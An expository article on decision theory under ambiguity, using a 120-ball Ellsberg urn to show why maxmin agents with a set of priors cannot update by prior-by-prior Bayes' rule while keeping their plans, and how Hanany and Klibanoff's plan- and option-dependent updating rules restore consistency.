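# Belief updates that depend on the agent's goals under ambiguity

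## Decisions under ambiguity and the Ellsberg urn

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose when it does not know which of several possible situations it faces. In the standard Bayesian version, the agent's beliefs are a single probability distribution over the situations, and its goal is a single measure of how good each outcome would be. When the agent receives evidence, it updates its probabilities using Bayes' rule, which does not depend on its goal.

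Economists and statisticians also study agents with too little information to settle on one probability distribution. Such an agent may consider a set of distributions and judge each option by the distribution under which that option does worst. Its beliefs are then harder to separate from its goals. To carry out the plan it judged best before receiving new information, the agent may have to update its beliefs differently depending on the possible payoffs and the other options it had.

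### States, acts and utility

A *state* is one complete way that the uncertain facts could turn out. An *act* is a list of what the agent gets in every possible state. For example, the act of carrying an umbrella gives the agent a dry walk if it rains, and a dry walk with a useless umbrella in hand if it doesn't.

*Utility* is a number that records how much the agent values an outcome. Theorists infer it from choices among gambles with known odds. If an agent is indifferent between a free dinner and a fair coin toss for either a concert ticket or nothing, the dinner's utility is halfway between that of the ticket and that of nothing. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. An act's *expected utility* is the average utility of its outcomes across states, weighted by the probability of each state. The agent's *prior* is the probability distribution it holds before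 the evidence arrives.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts obey a short list of axioms chooses as if it maximised expected utility under a single prior. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, count the sure-thing principle as one of the two axioms at the heart of Savage's theory. Under this principle, if two acts pay the same as each other in some states, the size of that common payment does not affect which act the agent prefers. The usual defence is that the acts tie if one of those states is true, so only the remaining states can give a reason to choose between them.

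An agent betting on a fair roulette wheel faces *risk*, because it knows the odds. It faces *ambiguity* when it has no single probability it is willing to rely on. The term comes from Daniel Ellsberg, whose 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* gives as likely examples the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. Ambiguity can be high even when evidence is plentiful, if the evidence conflicts. Many authors say "Knightian uncertainty" instead, after the economist Frank Knight. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that Knight thought people without objective odds would form a probability estimate anyway and act on it, so the label is a little unfair to him.

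### An urn with 120 balls

Ellsberg's best-known example is an urn of 90 balls in three colours. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version with 120. The agent knows that 40 balls are black and the other 80 are red or yellow, but it has no information about the proportion of red to yellow. Someone will draw one ball at random, so the three states are black, red and yellow. A bet is a list of three payoffs in that order, measured in utility, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

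The agent chooses between a bet on black and a bet on red under two arrangements, with payoffs listed in the order (black, red, yellow). In the first, yellow pays nothing, so the bet on black is (1, 0, 0) and the bet on red is (0, 1, 0). In the second, yellow pays 1 whichever colour the agent picks, so the bets become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

People typically choose the bet whose odds they know, which is black when yellow pays nothing and red when yellow pays 1. When yellow pays nothing, a bet on black wins on exactly 40 of the 120 balls, while a bet on red wins on an unknown number between 0 and 80. When yellow pays 1, a bet on red wins on exactly 80 balls, while a bet on black wins on 40 plus the unknown number of yellow balls.

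No single prior yields both preferences. Write P(black), P(red) and P(yellow) for the three probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser that prefers black when yellow pays nothing must have

P(black) > P(red).

If it also prefers red when yellow pays 1, it must have

P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second inequality gives P(red) > P(black), which contradicts the first. The contradiction holds for any prizes, as long as winning is better than losing. The choices also directly violate the sure-thing principle, because the two arrangements differ only in what yellow pays, and within each arrangement yellow pays the same on both bets.

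Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting such questions to colleagues and giving them time to think. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. Others violated them, realized they had, and on reflection still wanted to keep their choices. Savage was in this second group when Ellsberg last asked him. Experiments have since confirmed the pattern, though defenders of the single prior think people should not choose this way.

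### Choosing by the worst prior

An agent can make both choices without confusion if it holds a *credal set*, the set of priors that it does not rule out. This set is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members. In Hanany and Klibanoff's example, every prior in the set assigns probability 1/3 to black, *a* to red and 2/3 − *a* to yellow, where *a* ranges from 1/4 to 5/12 (between 30 and 50 red balls).

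Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1989, supplied the rule for choosing with such a set. Under *maxmin expected utility* the value of an act *f* is

V(f) = min { Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) : p ∈ C },

where C is the credal set, u is the utility function and the sum runs over the states s. The agent works out the expected utility of the act under every prior in the set, keeps the lowest figure, and chooses the act whose lowest figure is highest. For the urn this gives:

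| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Expected utility | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, yellow pays 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Red, yellow pays 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | *a* | 1/4 |
| Black, yellow pays 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − *a* | 7/12 |
| Red, yellow pays 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

When yellow pays nothing, black is chosen over red because its worst-case expected payoff is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for red. When yellow pays 1, red is chosen because its worst-case expected payoff is 2/3, compared with 7/12 for black. Any credal set that fixes the probability of black at 1/3 and lets that of red range from below 1/3 to above it produces the same two choices.

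The credal set is the same in all four rows, but the prior that sets the value changes. A bet on red that pays nothing on yellow does worst if red balls are scarce, at *a* = 1/4. A bet on black that also pays 1 on yellow does worst if yellow balls are scarce and red ones are therefore common, at *a* = 5/12. If we treated the worst prior as the agent's real opinion, we would have to conclude that its opinion about red changes with the bet on offer. Ellsberg noticed this about a closely related rule, and replied that such an agent is conservative rather than pessimistic, because it gives bad possibilities extra weight when it acts but does not expect the worst.

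That related rule can also produce an interval as narrow as 1/4 to 5/12 when the agent knows only that the number of red balls lies between 0 and 80. In Ellsberg's version, the agent has a best estimate of the probabilities but limited confidence in it. It scores an act by a weighted average of the expected utility under the estimate and the lowest expected utility over all the distributions it finds reasonable. If the estimate is 40 red and 40 yellow, every split of the 80 balls counts as reasonable, and the estimate gets a weight of 3/4, then a bet on red scores 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/4, which is its maxmin value in the table. The other bets also match their maxmin values, because mixing the estimate with the full range gives the priors with *a* between 1/4 and 5/12. The agent can therefore consider an urn with 20 red balls possible without putting the probability of drawing red as low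 as 1/6.

### What the agent's choices reveal

Gilboa and Schmeidler found axioms that an agent's preferences satisfy exactly when the maxmin rule represents those preferences with some credal set and some utility function. Most of the axioms are familiar from expected utility. They require that the agent can rank all acts consistently, that the ranking has no sudden jumps, and that the agent prefers an act that is better in every state.

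The new part concerns mixtures, where a random device with known odds decides which of two acts determines the agent's payoff. In expected-utility theory, mixing two acts in equal measure with the same third act never changes their ranking. The urn shows why an agent facing ambiguity might reject this. A bet that pays 1 on red and nothing on the other colours is worth 1/4, and so is the same bet on yellow. An equal mixture of the two bets pays 1/2 on any ball that is not black, so it is worth 1/3 whatever the split between red and yellow. Mixing the yellow bet with itself leaves its value at 1/4. Mixing each bet with the yellow bet therefore breaks the tie between them, because the red and yellow bets hedge each other. A split that lowers the chance of drawing red raises the chance of drawing yellow by the same amount.

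Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep the independence requirement only for mixtures with a constant act, which gives the same thing in every state and so cannot hedge. They call this certainty-independence. Under a further axiom, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

The uniqueness part of Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is important for what follows. The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and the credal set is unique unless the agent is indifferent among all acts. In the urn example, an observer could recover the credal set by asking the agent, for each of four bets, what known chance of winning they would accept as a fair exchange.

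- For a bet on black the answer is 1/3, so no prior in the set gives black less than 1/3.
- For a bet against black it is 2/3, so no prior gives black more than 1/3.
- For a bet on red it is 1/4, the lowest value of *a*.
- For a bet against red it is 7/12, so the highest value of *a* is 5/12.

The agent's credal set is convex, so it includes every distribution between its extremes. The observer can find the utilities of prizes from gambles with known odds, without using the urn. Before any evidence arrives, the agent's preferences therefore determine one credal set and, apart from scale, one utility function, so the observer can identify belief and goal separately.

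This holds only if the observer knows that the agent uses the maxmin rule. Consider an agent that gives weight 5/8 to an act's lowest expected utility and 3/8 to its highest, and whose set of priors contains every split of the 80 balls, with *a* anywhere from 0 to 2/3. It values a bet on red at 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4, and it ranks every other act on the three colours as the maxmin agent with the narrower set does. Machina and Siniscalchi report a similar example and conclude that nobody can distinguish the set of priors from the attitude to ambiguity under this mixed rule.

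There is still some reason to regard the maxmin agent's set of priors as its beliefs. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Gilboa, Schmeidler and two co-authors later showed that, under suitable axioms, the same set can be used for two kinds of comparison. One act is "objectively" at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. When the priors disagree, the maxmin rule over the same set settles the comparison. They disagree about whether to bet on black or red, for example, since red is better whenever *a* exceeds 1/3.

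### Other rules

The *smooth* model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji is one alternative to worst-case evaluation. The agent assigns probabilities to the priors, computes an act's expected utility under each, applies a curve that makes low values count for more, and averages the results. If the priors with *a* = 1/4 and *a* = 5/12 are equally likely and the curve is the square root, black beats red by 0.577 to 0.573 when yellow pays nothing, but loses by 0.815 to 0.816 when yellow pays 1. The model therefore produces the same pattern, though narrowly, without taking a minimum.

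*Variational* preferences still value an act by a minimum over priors, but they add a penalty to its expected utility under each prior. The penalty is larger for less plausible priors, so these affect the act's value only if its expected utility under them is low enough. The online chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* uses such preferences to handle both doubt about the prior over a family of statistical models and the worry that the whole family may be wrong.

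*Minimax regret* instead minimises the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent gets and the best it could have had in the state that turns out to be true. Both bets pay the same on a yellow ball, so regret there is zero whether yellow pays 0 or 1, and each bet's regrets are the same in both arrangements. With the credal set above, the worst expected regret is 5/12 for betting on black and 1/3 for betting on red. The agent therefore bets on red both times, so this rule cannot explain the choices people make.

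### Plans and later choices

Now suppose someone looks at the ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow before the agent picks a colour. The agent can decide in advance which colour it will back if it hears "not yellow". Its *feasible set* is all the acts open to it in the decision problem. The *off-event payoff* of a plan is what the plan would have paid in the states that the evidence has ruled out, which here is the 0 or 1 on yellow.

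An agent is *dynamically consistent* if the plan it judged best before seeing the evidence is still one it judges best afterwards. Hanany and Klibanoff compare the plan only with feasible acts that have the same off-event payoffs. Without this restriction, a gambler who spread a fixed budget over several events would unreasonably count as inconsistent, because once one event happened he would always wish he had bet the whole budget on it. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) states the condition from later preferences to current ones. If the agent will find one act at least as good as another whatever it learns next, it already finds that act at least as good now. Under either version, an agent that plans to bet on red if told "not yellow" does not strictly prefer black once it is told this.

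*Consequentialism*, which here is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name, is a condition only on the choice an agent makes after observing an event. That choice must depend only on what can still happen, not on past options or on payoffs in cases now ruled out. Epstein and Schneider include this in their axioms by requiring the agent to be indifferent between two acts that have the same outcomes from then on in every state that is still possible. A consequentialist agent that hears "not yellow" therefore bets on the same colour whether a yellow ball would have paid 0 or 1, unless it is indifferent between the two colours.

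## Why a set of priors breaks the separation of belief from goals

An expected-utility maximiser with a single prior can be both dynamically consistent and consequentialist simply by updating with Bayes' rule. A maxmin agent facing the urn cannot, because it combines the payoffs on the event it observes with the payoffs elsewhere in a different way.

### With one prior, the off-event payoff cancels

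Let E be the event that the agent will learn, such as "not yellow", and let f and g be two plans that pay the same as each other outside E. Expected utility is a sum over states, so it splits into a part from E and a part from the remaining states:

EU(f) = Σ(s in E) p(s) · u(f(s)) + Σ(s not in E) p(s) · u(f(s)).

The second sum is the same for f and g, so it cannot affect which plan is better. That leaves the sum over E. Dividing it by P(E), the prior probability of the event, doesn't change the ranking either, as long as P(E) is above zero. After the division, each state s in E has weight p(s)/P(E), which is the probability Bayes' rule assigns to s once E has occurred. The agent therefore ranks the two plans the same way before and after the evidence.

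Suppose the agent's only prior matches an urn with 40 black, 50 red and 30 yellow balls, and that yellow pays some amount y whichever colour the agent bets on. A bet on black is worth 1/3 + y/4 and a bet on red is worth 5/12 + y/4, so the bet on red is worth 1/12 more for every y. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule gives 4/9 to black and 5/9 to red. The bet on red is now worth 1/9 more, which is the old difference divided by 3/4, the prior probability of "not yellow".

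Other updating rules fail this test. If the same agent moved to even odds on black and red, it could go wrong when choosing between 1 on black and 0.9 on red. Leaving out yellow, red is better in advance (0.375 to 0.333), but after the evidence the agent would take black (0.5 to 0.45). Hanany and Klibanoff prove that, for expected-utility maximisers, Bayes' rule is the only rule that is dynamically consistent and does not vary with the feasible set. The requirement about the feasible set is needed because, if the agent only ever chose between 1 on black and 1 on red, any posterior that gave red at least 1/2 would have kept it to its plan.

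Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, give a short proof that consistency implies Bayes' rule, which they describe as the standard justification for Bayesian updating in economics. If the agent ranks acts after a signal exactly as it ranked the corresponding plans before, then its posterior and the conditional probabilities from its prior represent the same ranking. For a fixed utility function, only one probability distribution can represent an expected-utility ranking, so the two must be equal.

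The posterior p(s)/P(E) does not depend on the utility function. Two people with the same prior and opposite aims can therefore share a posterior, and a statistician can compute it without knowing what either of them wants.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, connects this to the sure-thing principle. In Savage's approach, "f is better than g given E" means that the agent prefers f to g when both acts have the same payoffs outside E. This definition works only if the preference stays the same whatever those shared payoffs are, which is what the sure-thing principle requires. People who make the typical choices in the urn violate the principle, so which colour they prefer given "not yellow" depends on what yellow would have paid.

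### Hearing "not yellow" with a set of priors

The most direct way to extend Bayes' rule to a credal set is *prior-by-prior updating*, which many economists call full Bayesian updating. The agent applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and keeps all the results. In the urn, a prior that gives red the probability *a* gives "not yellow" the probability 1/3 + *a*, so

P(black | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + *a*).

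The probability of black is 4/7 when *a* = 1/4 and 4/9 when *a* = 5/12. The probability of red is one minus that, so it ranges from 3/7 to 5/9. The worst case is now 4/9 for a bet on black and 3/7 for a bet on red. The agent prefers black by 1/63 whether yellow would have paid 0 or 1, because yellow's payoff no longer enters the calculation.

If yellow pays 0, the agent planned to back black and does so. If yellow pays 1, it planned to back red but switches to black after hearing "not yellow". By the agent's own valuation before the evidence, this switch replaces the act (0, 1, 1), worth 2/3, with (1, 0, 1), worth 7/12. The agent knew that it might hear "not yellow" and had already decided what to do in that case.

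Learning "not yellow" removes the hedge between red and yellow. While a yellow ball is still possible and pays 1, extra yellow balls make up for any shortage of red ones. Once yellow is ruled out, nothing offsets that shortage. The agent now judges red by the prior with 30 red and 50 yellow balls, even though the original plan was worth 2/3 under every prior, including that one.

The maxmin rule minimizes the sum of the part from E and the part from the other states, so the off-event payoff helps determine which prior sets an act's value. Raising the payoff on yellow from 0 to 1 adds 1/4 to the value of a bet on black and 5/12 to the value of a bet on red. With a single prior, it would add the same amount to both.

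Black comes out ahead whenever *a* can range equally far above and below 1/3, so the result doesn't depend on the particular numbers that gave a margin of 1/63. Maximum likelihood updating, another standard rule, also fails. It keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability, which here leaves *a* = 5/12, under which red has probability 5/9. The agent then bets on red in both cases, and so breaks its plan when yellow pays 0. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that every updating rule previously proposed for such preferences reverses at least one of the two plans. The two plans are bets on different colours, so a rule that ignores the payoff on yellow will break one of them, because it ranks the colours the same way both times.

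### Changing nothing but the payoff on yellow

Now let yellow pay y, a number between 0 and 1, whichever colour the agent backs, and suppose that the agent has to name one colour. The bet on black, (1, 0, y), still does worst at *a* = 5/12 and the bet on red, (0, 1, y), at *a* = 1/4. Their values before the evidence are

V(black) = 1/3 + y/4

V(red) = 1/4 + 5y/12,

and these are equal when y = 1/2.

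| Payoff on yellow | Value of black | Value of red | Best plan for "not yellow" | Choice after prior-by-prior updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | Black | Black |
| 1/4 | 0.396 | 0.354 | Black | Black |
| 1/2 | 0.458 | 0.458 | Either | Black |
| 3/4 | 0.521 | 0.563 | Red | Black |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.667 | Red | Black |

Every row has the same credal set, evidence, and payoffs on black and red. The rows differ only in the payoff on a color that the agent now knows was not drawn.

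That difference can be purely one of taste. Suppose a winning colour brings £50 and a yellow ball brings a concert ticket. On a scale where winning nothing is worth 0 and winning £50 is worth 1, Ann values the ticket at 1/4 and Ben values it at 3/4. They have the same credal set, face the same bets and hear the same evidence. Ann's best plan is to back black and Ben's is to back red. If both mean to keep to their plans, they must rank black and red differently after learning "not yellow", even though neither can now win the ticket. Had they shared a single prior, the value each placed on the ticket would not have affected that ranking.

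With only the bets on black and red, an agent that gave black a probability of exactly 1/2 after "not yellow" would be indifferent between them and could follow either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option, which pays 19/36 on black or red and the same as the other bets on yellow. In advance, this option is worse than the planned bet in both versions of the problem. It is worth 0.308 against 0.333 when yellow pays 0, and 0.646 against 0.667 when yellow pays 1. After "not yellow", however, it pays 19/36 for certain. To stay with black, the agent must therefore give black a probability of at least 19/36 under every posterior it retains. To stay with red, it must give red at least 19/36, and so black at most 17/36. No set of posteriors can meet both conditions, so a maxmin agent that keeps to its plans must hold different beliefs about the same ball after the same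 evidence, depending on what yellow would have paid.

Letting the agent randomise doesn't restore the separation either. If the agent can use a device with known odds to pick the colour, its best plan is to back black with probability 1 − y. This plan is worth (1 + y)/3 under every prior in the set, so it is a complete hedge. But after prior-by-prior updating, the agent's best choice is to toss a fair coin between the colours, whatever the value of y, so it departs from its plan unless y is 1/2.

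### Three conditions that conflict

These calculations also assume *reduction*, which means that the agent cares only about which act results from its plan, not about the order in which it learns things and makes choices. This is why the plan "back red if told 'not yellow'" had the same value as a bet on red placed at the start.

Reduction, consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply the sure-thing principle, if they hold for every event the agent might observe. This requires a form of dynamic consistency in which the rankings before and after the evidence always agree, including on ties. To see why the principle follows, take an event E and two acts f and g. Let h and k be two different ways of filling in the payoffs outside E.

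1. Suppose that the agent prefers f to g in advance when h fills in the payoffs outside E. By reduction, it has the same preference between two plans in a problem where it first learns whether E has occurred and, if so, receives f or g.
2. By dynamic consistency, it still prefers f to g once it learns that E has occurred.
3. By consequentialism, it would have the same preference at that point if k had filled in the payoffs outside E.
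4. By dynamic consistency and reduction again, it prefers f to g in advance when k fills in those payoffs.

The payoffs outside E therefore never affect the ranking. If the agent also satisfies Savage's other axioms, it maximises expected utility with a single prior and, by the argument about cancelling payoffs, updates by Bayes' rule. In the urn example, E is "not yellow", f and g are the bets on black and red, and h and k pay 0 and 1 on yellow. An agent that satisfies the three conditions cannot make the choices Ellsberg described. The proof does not rely on a minimum, so the same conflict arises for the smooth model whenever it produces those choices.

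Several authors proved versions of this result, which Siniscalchi calls "essentially, a folk theorem". Karni and Schmeidler's *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory* (1991) covers gambles whose odds the agent knows, where the independence requirement on mixtures takes the place of the sure-thing principle. Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) derives both expected utility and Bayesian updating for agents whose probabilities are subjective. Economists had long taken this version for granted, but according to Ghirardato nobody had explicitly proved it in a fully subjective framework.

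Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, reached a related conclusion without full consequentialism. As Wang (2003) summarises it in *Conditional preferences and updating*, an agent that keeps dynamic consistency and all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle must update in a Bayesian way. Hanany and Klibanoff explain that, under the form of consistency involved, the agent compares two acts after E by giving both the payoffs its chosen plan would have had outside E, then applying its original preferences. Payoffs outside E can therefore still matter. Even so, if Savage's remaining axioms hold both before and after the evidence, the agent's choices must fit a single probability distribution, though it need not maximise expected utility. This rules out the Ellsberg choices. To make those choices consistently, an agent must therefore drop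 consequentialism and also either weaken dynamic consistency or give up another of Savage's axioms.

*Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* disputes the claim that dynamic consistency, consequentialism and non-expected utility are incompatible. The proof of incompatibility applies dynamic consistency to events in the state space. The paper argues that a reasonable version should apply to the contingencies the agent envisages, which may differ from those events. It formulates such a version and shows that it is compatible with both consequentialism and non-expected utility. The four steps above remain valid for the condition they use, but on this view an agent need not accept that condition.

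### What each view gives up

Siniscalchi argues that, assuming reduction, a theory can fully satisfy only two of three properties: consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and no restrictions on an agent's attitudes to ambiguity. Siniscalchi adds that a theory can instead satisfy all three in part.

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism. Their agent plans to back black when yellow pays 0 and red when yellow pays 1, and after learning "not yellow" it still finds the planned bet at least as good as the other. But its updated beliefs then depend on the decision problem it was in. Siniscalchi (2011) gives up dynamic consistency instead. An agent of this kind that updates prior by prior backs black after "not yellow" in both cases. When yellow pays 1, it foresees that it will depart from the plan it preferred, and takes this into account in its earlier choices.

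Epstein and Schneider keep all three conditions, but only for information that arrives on one fixed schedule and only for some credal sets. The set must be *rectangular*, meaning that combining any first-stage probabilities from the set with any conditional probabilities from the set for the next stage gives a prior that is also in the set. The urn's set is not rectangular when the first stage reveals whether the ball is yellow. One prior in the set gives "not yellow" a probability of 7/12, and another gives black a probability of 4/9 after "not yellow". Combining the two gives black a probability of 7/27, or about 31 balls out of 120, although the agent knows that 40 are black.

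Hanany and Klibanoff classify Wang's theory as one that gives up reduction. Wang's agent chooses among profiles that record the flow of information separately from the flow of consumption, so it can value two plans differently when they deliver the same consumption in every state but information at different times. Giving up reduction does not restore the Ellsberg choices in the two-stage urn, because an agent that plans consistently and ignores payoffs it can no longer receive has the same preference between the colours whatever yellow pays.

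An agent with a single prior satisfies all three conditions with any information schedule. It gives up the Ellsberg choices themselves.

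## Updating that takes the plan and the options into account

An agent can make the Ellsberg choices and still follow its plans if the decision problem influences which of its priors it updates. Hanany and Klibanoff worked out how a maxmin agent can do this. Their rules were the first to reconcile Ellsberg's pattern with dynamic consistency for every event that has positive probability under all the priors.

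Their case for such rules starts from the agent's position before the evidence arrives. If the agent could choose in advance the rule that will govern its later choices, it would value no rule more highly than one that carries out its best plan. When yellow pays 1, prior-by-prior updating makes the agent switch from an act worth 2/3 to one worth 7/12. An agent that foresaw this switch would pay up to 1/12 not to hear whether the ball is yellow, even though the information is free.

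An agent that does not foresee its change of mind can end up with less in every state than it could have had. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) shows this for the smooth model, and it can also happen to the maxmin agent. Suppose yellow pays 1, and the agent can either wait or commit to black at once for a bonus of 0.01 whichever ball is drawn. Committing is worth about 0.593. Waiting seems to be worth 2/3 because the agent expects to back red, so it waits. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it updates prior by prior and backs black. It now holds (1, 0, 1), having turned down (1.01, 0.01, 1.01).

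### What consistency requires

An updating rule in this framework takes the agent's preferences before the evidence, the event E, the feasible set B, and the act g that the agent chose from B, and returns a new ranking of acts. Hanany and Klibanoff require the new ranking to be a maxmin ranking with the same utility function as before, and to give no weight to payoffs outside E. Their agent therefore satisfies only part of consequentialism. After learning "not yellow", it ignores what it would have received on yellow, but its set of posteriors may still depend on B and g.

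A further axiom limits how far that set can move. Learning E must not lower the worst-case value of any act on E below its value under prior-by-prior updating. Together with the other requirements, this is equivalent to requiring that every posterior come from applying Bayes' rule to some prior in the credal set. In the urn, the updated probability of black therefore stays between 4/9 and 4/7 whatever the agent wants.

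Under the dynamic consistency axiom, if f is in B and pays the same as g outside E, then after E the agent finds g at least as good as f.

An agent may have good reason to wish afterwards that it had chosen an act that differs from g outside E, like the gambler who spreads a fixed budget over several events. In advance, the agent prefers (1, 1, 1), worth 1, to (1.2, 1.2, 0), worth 0.7. But after it learns "not yellow", (1.2, 1.2, 0) pays more on both remaining colours. An axiom that ruled out this change of ranking would conflict with the principle that more is better.

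### Choosing which priors to update

Every rule that meets these requirements works in three steps.

1. Find the priors in the credal set that support the plan. These are the priors under which g has at least as high an expected utility as every feasible act that matches it outside E. The payoffs outside E cancel, so g is also best under the Bayesian posterior of each such prior.
2. Pick one of these priors, r, and apply Bayes' rule to get its posterior, r(· | E).
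3. Add the posteriors of any other priors in the credal set, provided that they give g at least as high an expected utility as r(· | E) does. The resulting set must be closed and convex.

The proof that this keeps the agent to its plan is brief. Step 3 admits only posteriors that value g at least as highly as r(· | E), so the lowest value of g over the new set is its value under r(· | E). By step 1, no rival f does better than g under r(· | E). The lowest value of f over the set cannot exceed its value under any one member. Therefore

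lowest value of f ≤ value of f under r(· | E) ≤ value of g under r(· | E) = lowest value of g.

Hanany and Klibanoff also prove that step 1 always finds at least one prior if the agent can randomise among its options. Different choices of r can lead to different sets. The largest set comes from the supporting prior under whose posterior g has the lowest value, and it excludes only the posteriors that consistency rules out. The sets below are the largest ones unless stated otherwise. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study a related rule that updates only the least favourable prior, the one that minimises the best achievable expected payoff. They note that its posterior need not equal the full set that supports the plan.

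In the urn, when yellow pays 0, the plan is to back black. The supporting priors are those with *a* at most 1/3, which make black at least as likely as red. Under their posteriors, the probability of black is between 1/2 and 4/7. Step 3 adds nothing, because the probability of black is below 1/2 under every other posterior. When yellow pays 1, the plan is to back red, the supporting priors have *a* of at least 1/3, and the updated probability of black is between 4/9 and 1/2. In both cases, the agent keeps only the part of the prior-by-prior range that supports its plan.

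Step 3 makes a difference when yellow pays 1/2. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose its colour, that is its best plan, with an expected payoff of 1/2 under every prior. Only *a* = 1/3 supports this plan, since under any other prior, choosing one of the colours outright has a higher expected payoff. But the coin toss has an expected payoff of 1/2 whether the ball is black or red, so its expected payoff is the same under every posterior, and step 3 restores them all. The agent's updated range is the full 4/9 to 4/7. The largest rule also agrees with prior-by-prior updating whenever the credal set is rectangular for the event in question.

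### An option that the agent turns down

The agent's two ranges share one posterior, in which black and red are equally likely. Adding the hedge from the earlier example, which pays 19/36 on black or red, removes this overlap. The agent must keep only priors with *a* at most 17/57 (about 36 red balls) to turn down the hedge for black, and only priors with *a* at least 19/51 (about 45 red balls) to turn it down for red.

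| Payoff on yellow | Hedge on offer | Plan for "not yellow" | Red balls under the priors kept | Updated probability of black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Black | 30 to 40 | 1/2 to 4/7 |
| 1 | No | Red | 40 to 50 | 4/9 to 1/2 |
| 0 | Yes | Black | 30 to 35.8 | 19/36 to 4/7 |
| 1 | Yes | Red | 44.7 to 50 | 4/9 to 17/36 |

When the hedge is available, the agent drops every posterior between 17/36 and 19/36 in both problems, because the hedge would be the best choice under them. Any sure payoff between 1/2 and 5/9, not just 19/36, separates the two ranges. The hedge beats a coin toss between the colours if it pays more than 1/2, and the agent still prefers its original plan in advance if the hedge pays less than 5/9.

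### Why no rule can ignore the options

Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no consistent rule can depend on the plan alone and ignore the alternatives. The table does not rule out such a rule, because the range from 19/36 to 4/7 would keep the agent to black whether or not the hedge was available. Their result covers every rule that produces a maxmin ranking with the original utilities and no weight outside E, even if its posteriors do not come from the credal set.

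The proof uses the urn and a single plan, g = (2, 1, 1), which is the best choice in two different problems.

- In the first problem, the agent can trade payoff on black for payoff on red at a rate of one for one. Its options run from (3, 0, 1) to (3/2, 3/2, 1).
- In the second, each unit given up on black buys 5/4 units on red. The options run from (22/9, 4/9, 1) to (14/9, 14/9, 1).

All these acts pay at least as much on black as on red. After "not yellow", their worst case is therefore the posterior with the lowest probability of black. If that probability is β, the plan is worth 2β + (1 − β) = 1 + β.

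In the first problem, (3, 0, 1) is worth 3β, which beats the plan if β is above 1/2. The option (3/2, 3/2, 1) is worth 3/2, which beats the plan if β is below 1/2. The agent therefore keeps to its plan only if β is exactly 1/2. In the second problem, (14/9, 14/9, 1) beats the plan if β is below 5/9, and (22/9, 4/9, 1) beats it if β is above 5/9, so β must be exactly 5/9. The updated beliefs must therefore differ between the two problems, even though the credal set, the evidence and the plan are the same.

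The geometric reason is a kink in the agent's preferences. A graph can show it with the payoff on yellow fixed at 1, the payoff on black along one axis and the payoff on red along the other. An indifference curve joins the acts that the agent values equally. In advance, the curve through g bends sharply at g, because g pays the same on red as on yellow. If red paid less than yellow, the worst case would be an urn with many red balls, and the agent would accept 4/5 of a unit on red for each unit it gave up on black. If red paid more than yellow, the worst case would be an urn with few red balls, and the agent would demand 4/3 of a unit. Therefore, g is the best choice at every rate of exchange between 4/5 and 4/3, including 1 and 5/4.

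After "not yellow", the comparison between red and yellow no longer matters. The new curve can bend only where black and red pay the same, so it is straight near g, with an exchange rate of β/(1 − β). A straight line through g can match only one rate, and the options determine which rate is needed. A rate of 1 requires β = 1/2, and a rate of 5/4 requires β = 5/9. With a single prior this problem doesn't arise, because the curve is also straight before the evidence arrives.

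### Which features of the problem matter

The payoff on yellow affects the largest updated set only by determining which plan is best. It cancels in step 1 and does not appear in step 3. Ann, who values the concert ticket on yellow at 1/4, plans to back black and updates to between 1/2 and 4/7. Ben, who values it at 3/4, plans to back red and updates to between 4/9 and 1/2. If Ann lost all interest in the concert, her updated beliefs would stay the same, because black would still be her best bet.

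Many options are also irrelevant. Hanany and Klibanoff show that the largest rule depends only on options that match the plan outside E and are not dominated on E by another such option. Adding a sure payoff of 0.4 on black and red would therefore change nothing for an agent that can toss a coin between the colours, because the toss already offers 1/2 on each.

Whether an option is dominated can depend on the agent's tastes. Suppose that a winning colour brings £50, the hedge brings £25 on black or red, and yellow brings nothing. If an agent values £25 halfway between nothing and £50, the hedge is no better than the coin toss, and the agent's updated probability of black ranges from 1/2 to 4/7. If a more cautious agent values £25 at 19/36 of the way from nothing to £50, the range is from 19/36 to 4/7. The two agents started with the same credal set, heard the same evidence and backed the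 same colour, so they differ only in their attitude to risk. Changing the zero point or unit of the utility scale does not affect the updated set.

When several acts tie for best, a rule can also avoid depending on which one the agent chose. Hanany and Klibanoff first strengthen consistency slightly, requiring that any feasible act that tied with the plan and matches it outside E still ties with it after the update. They then compute the largest set of posteriors for each tied act and keep only the posteriors that appear in every set. The resulting set is never empty, but it can be very small.

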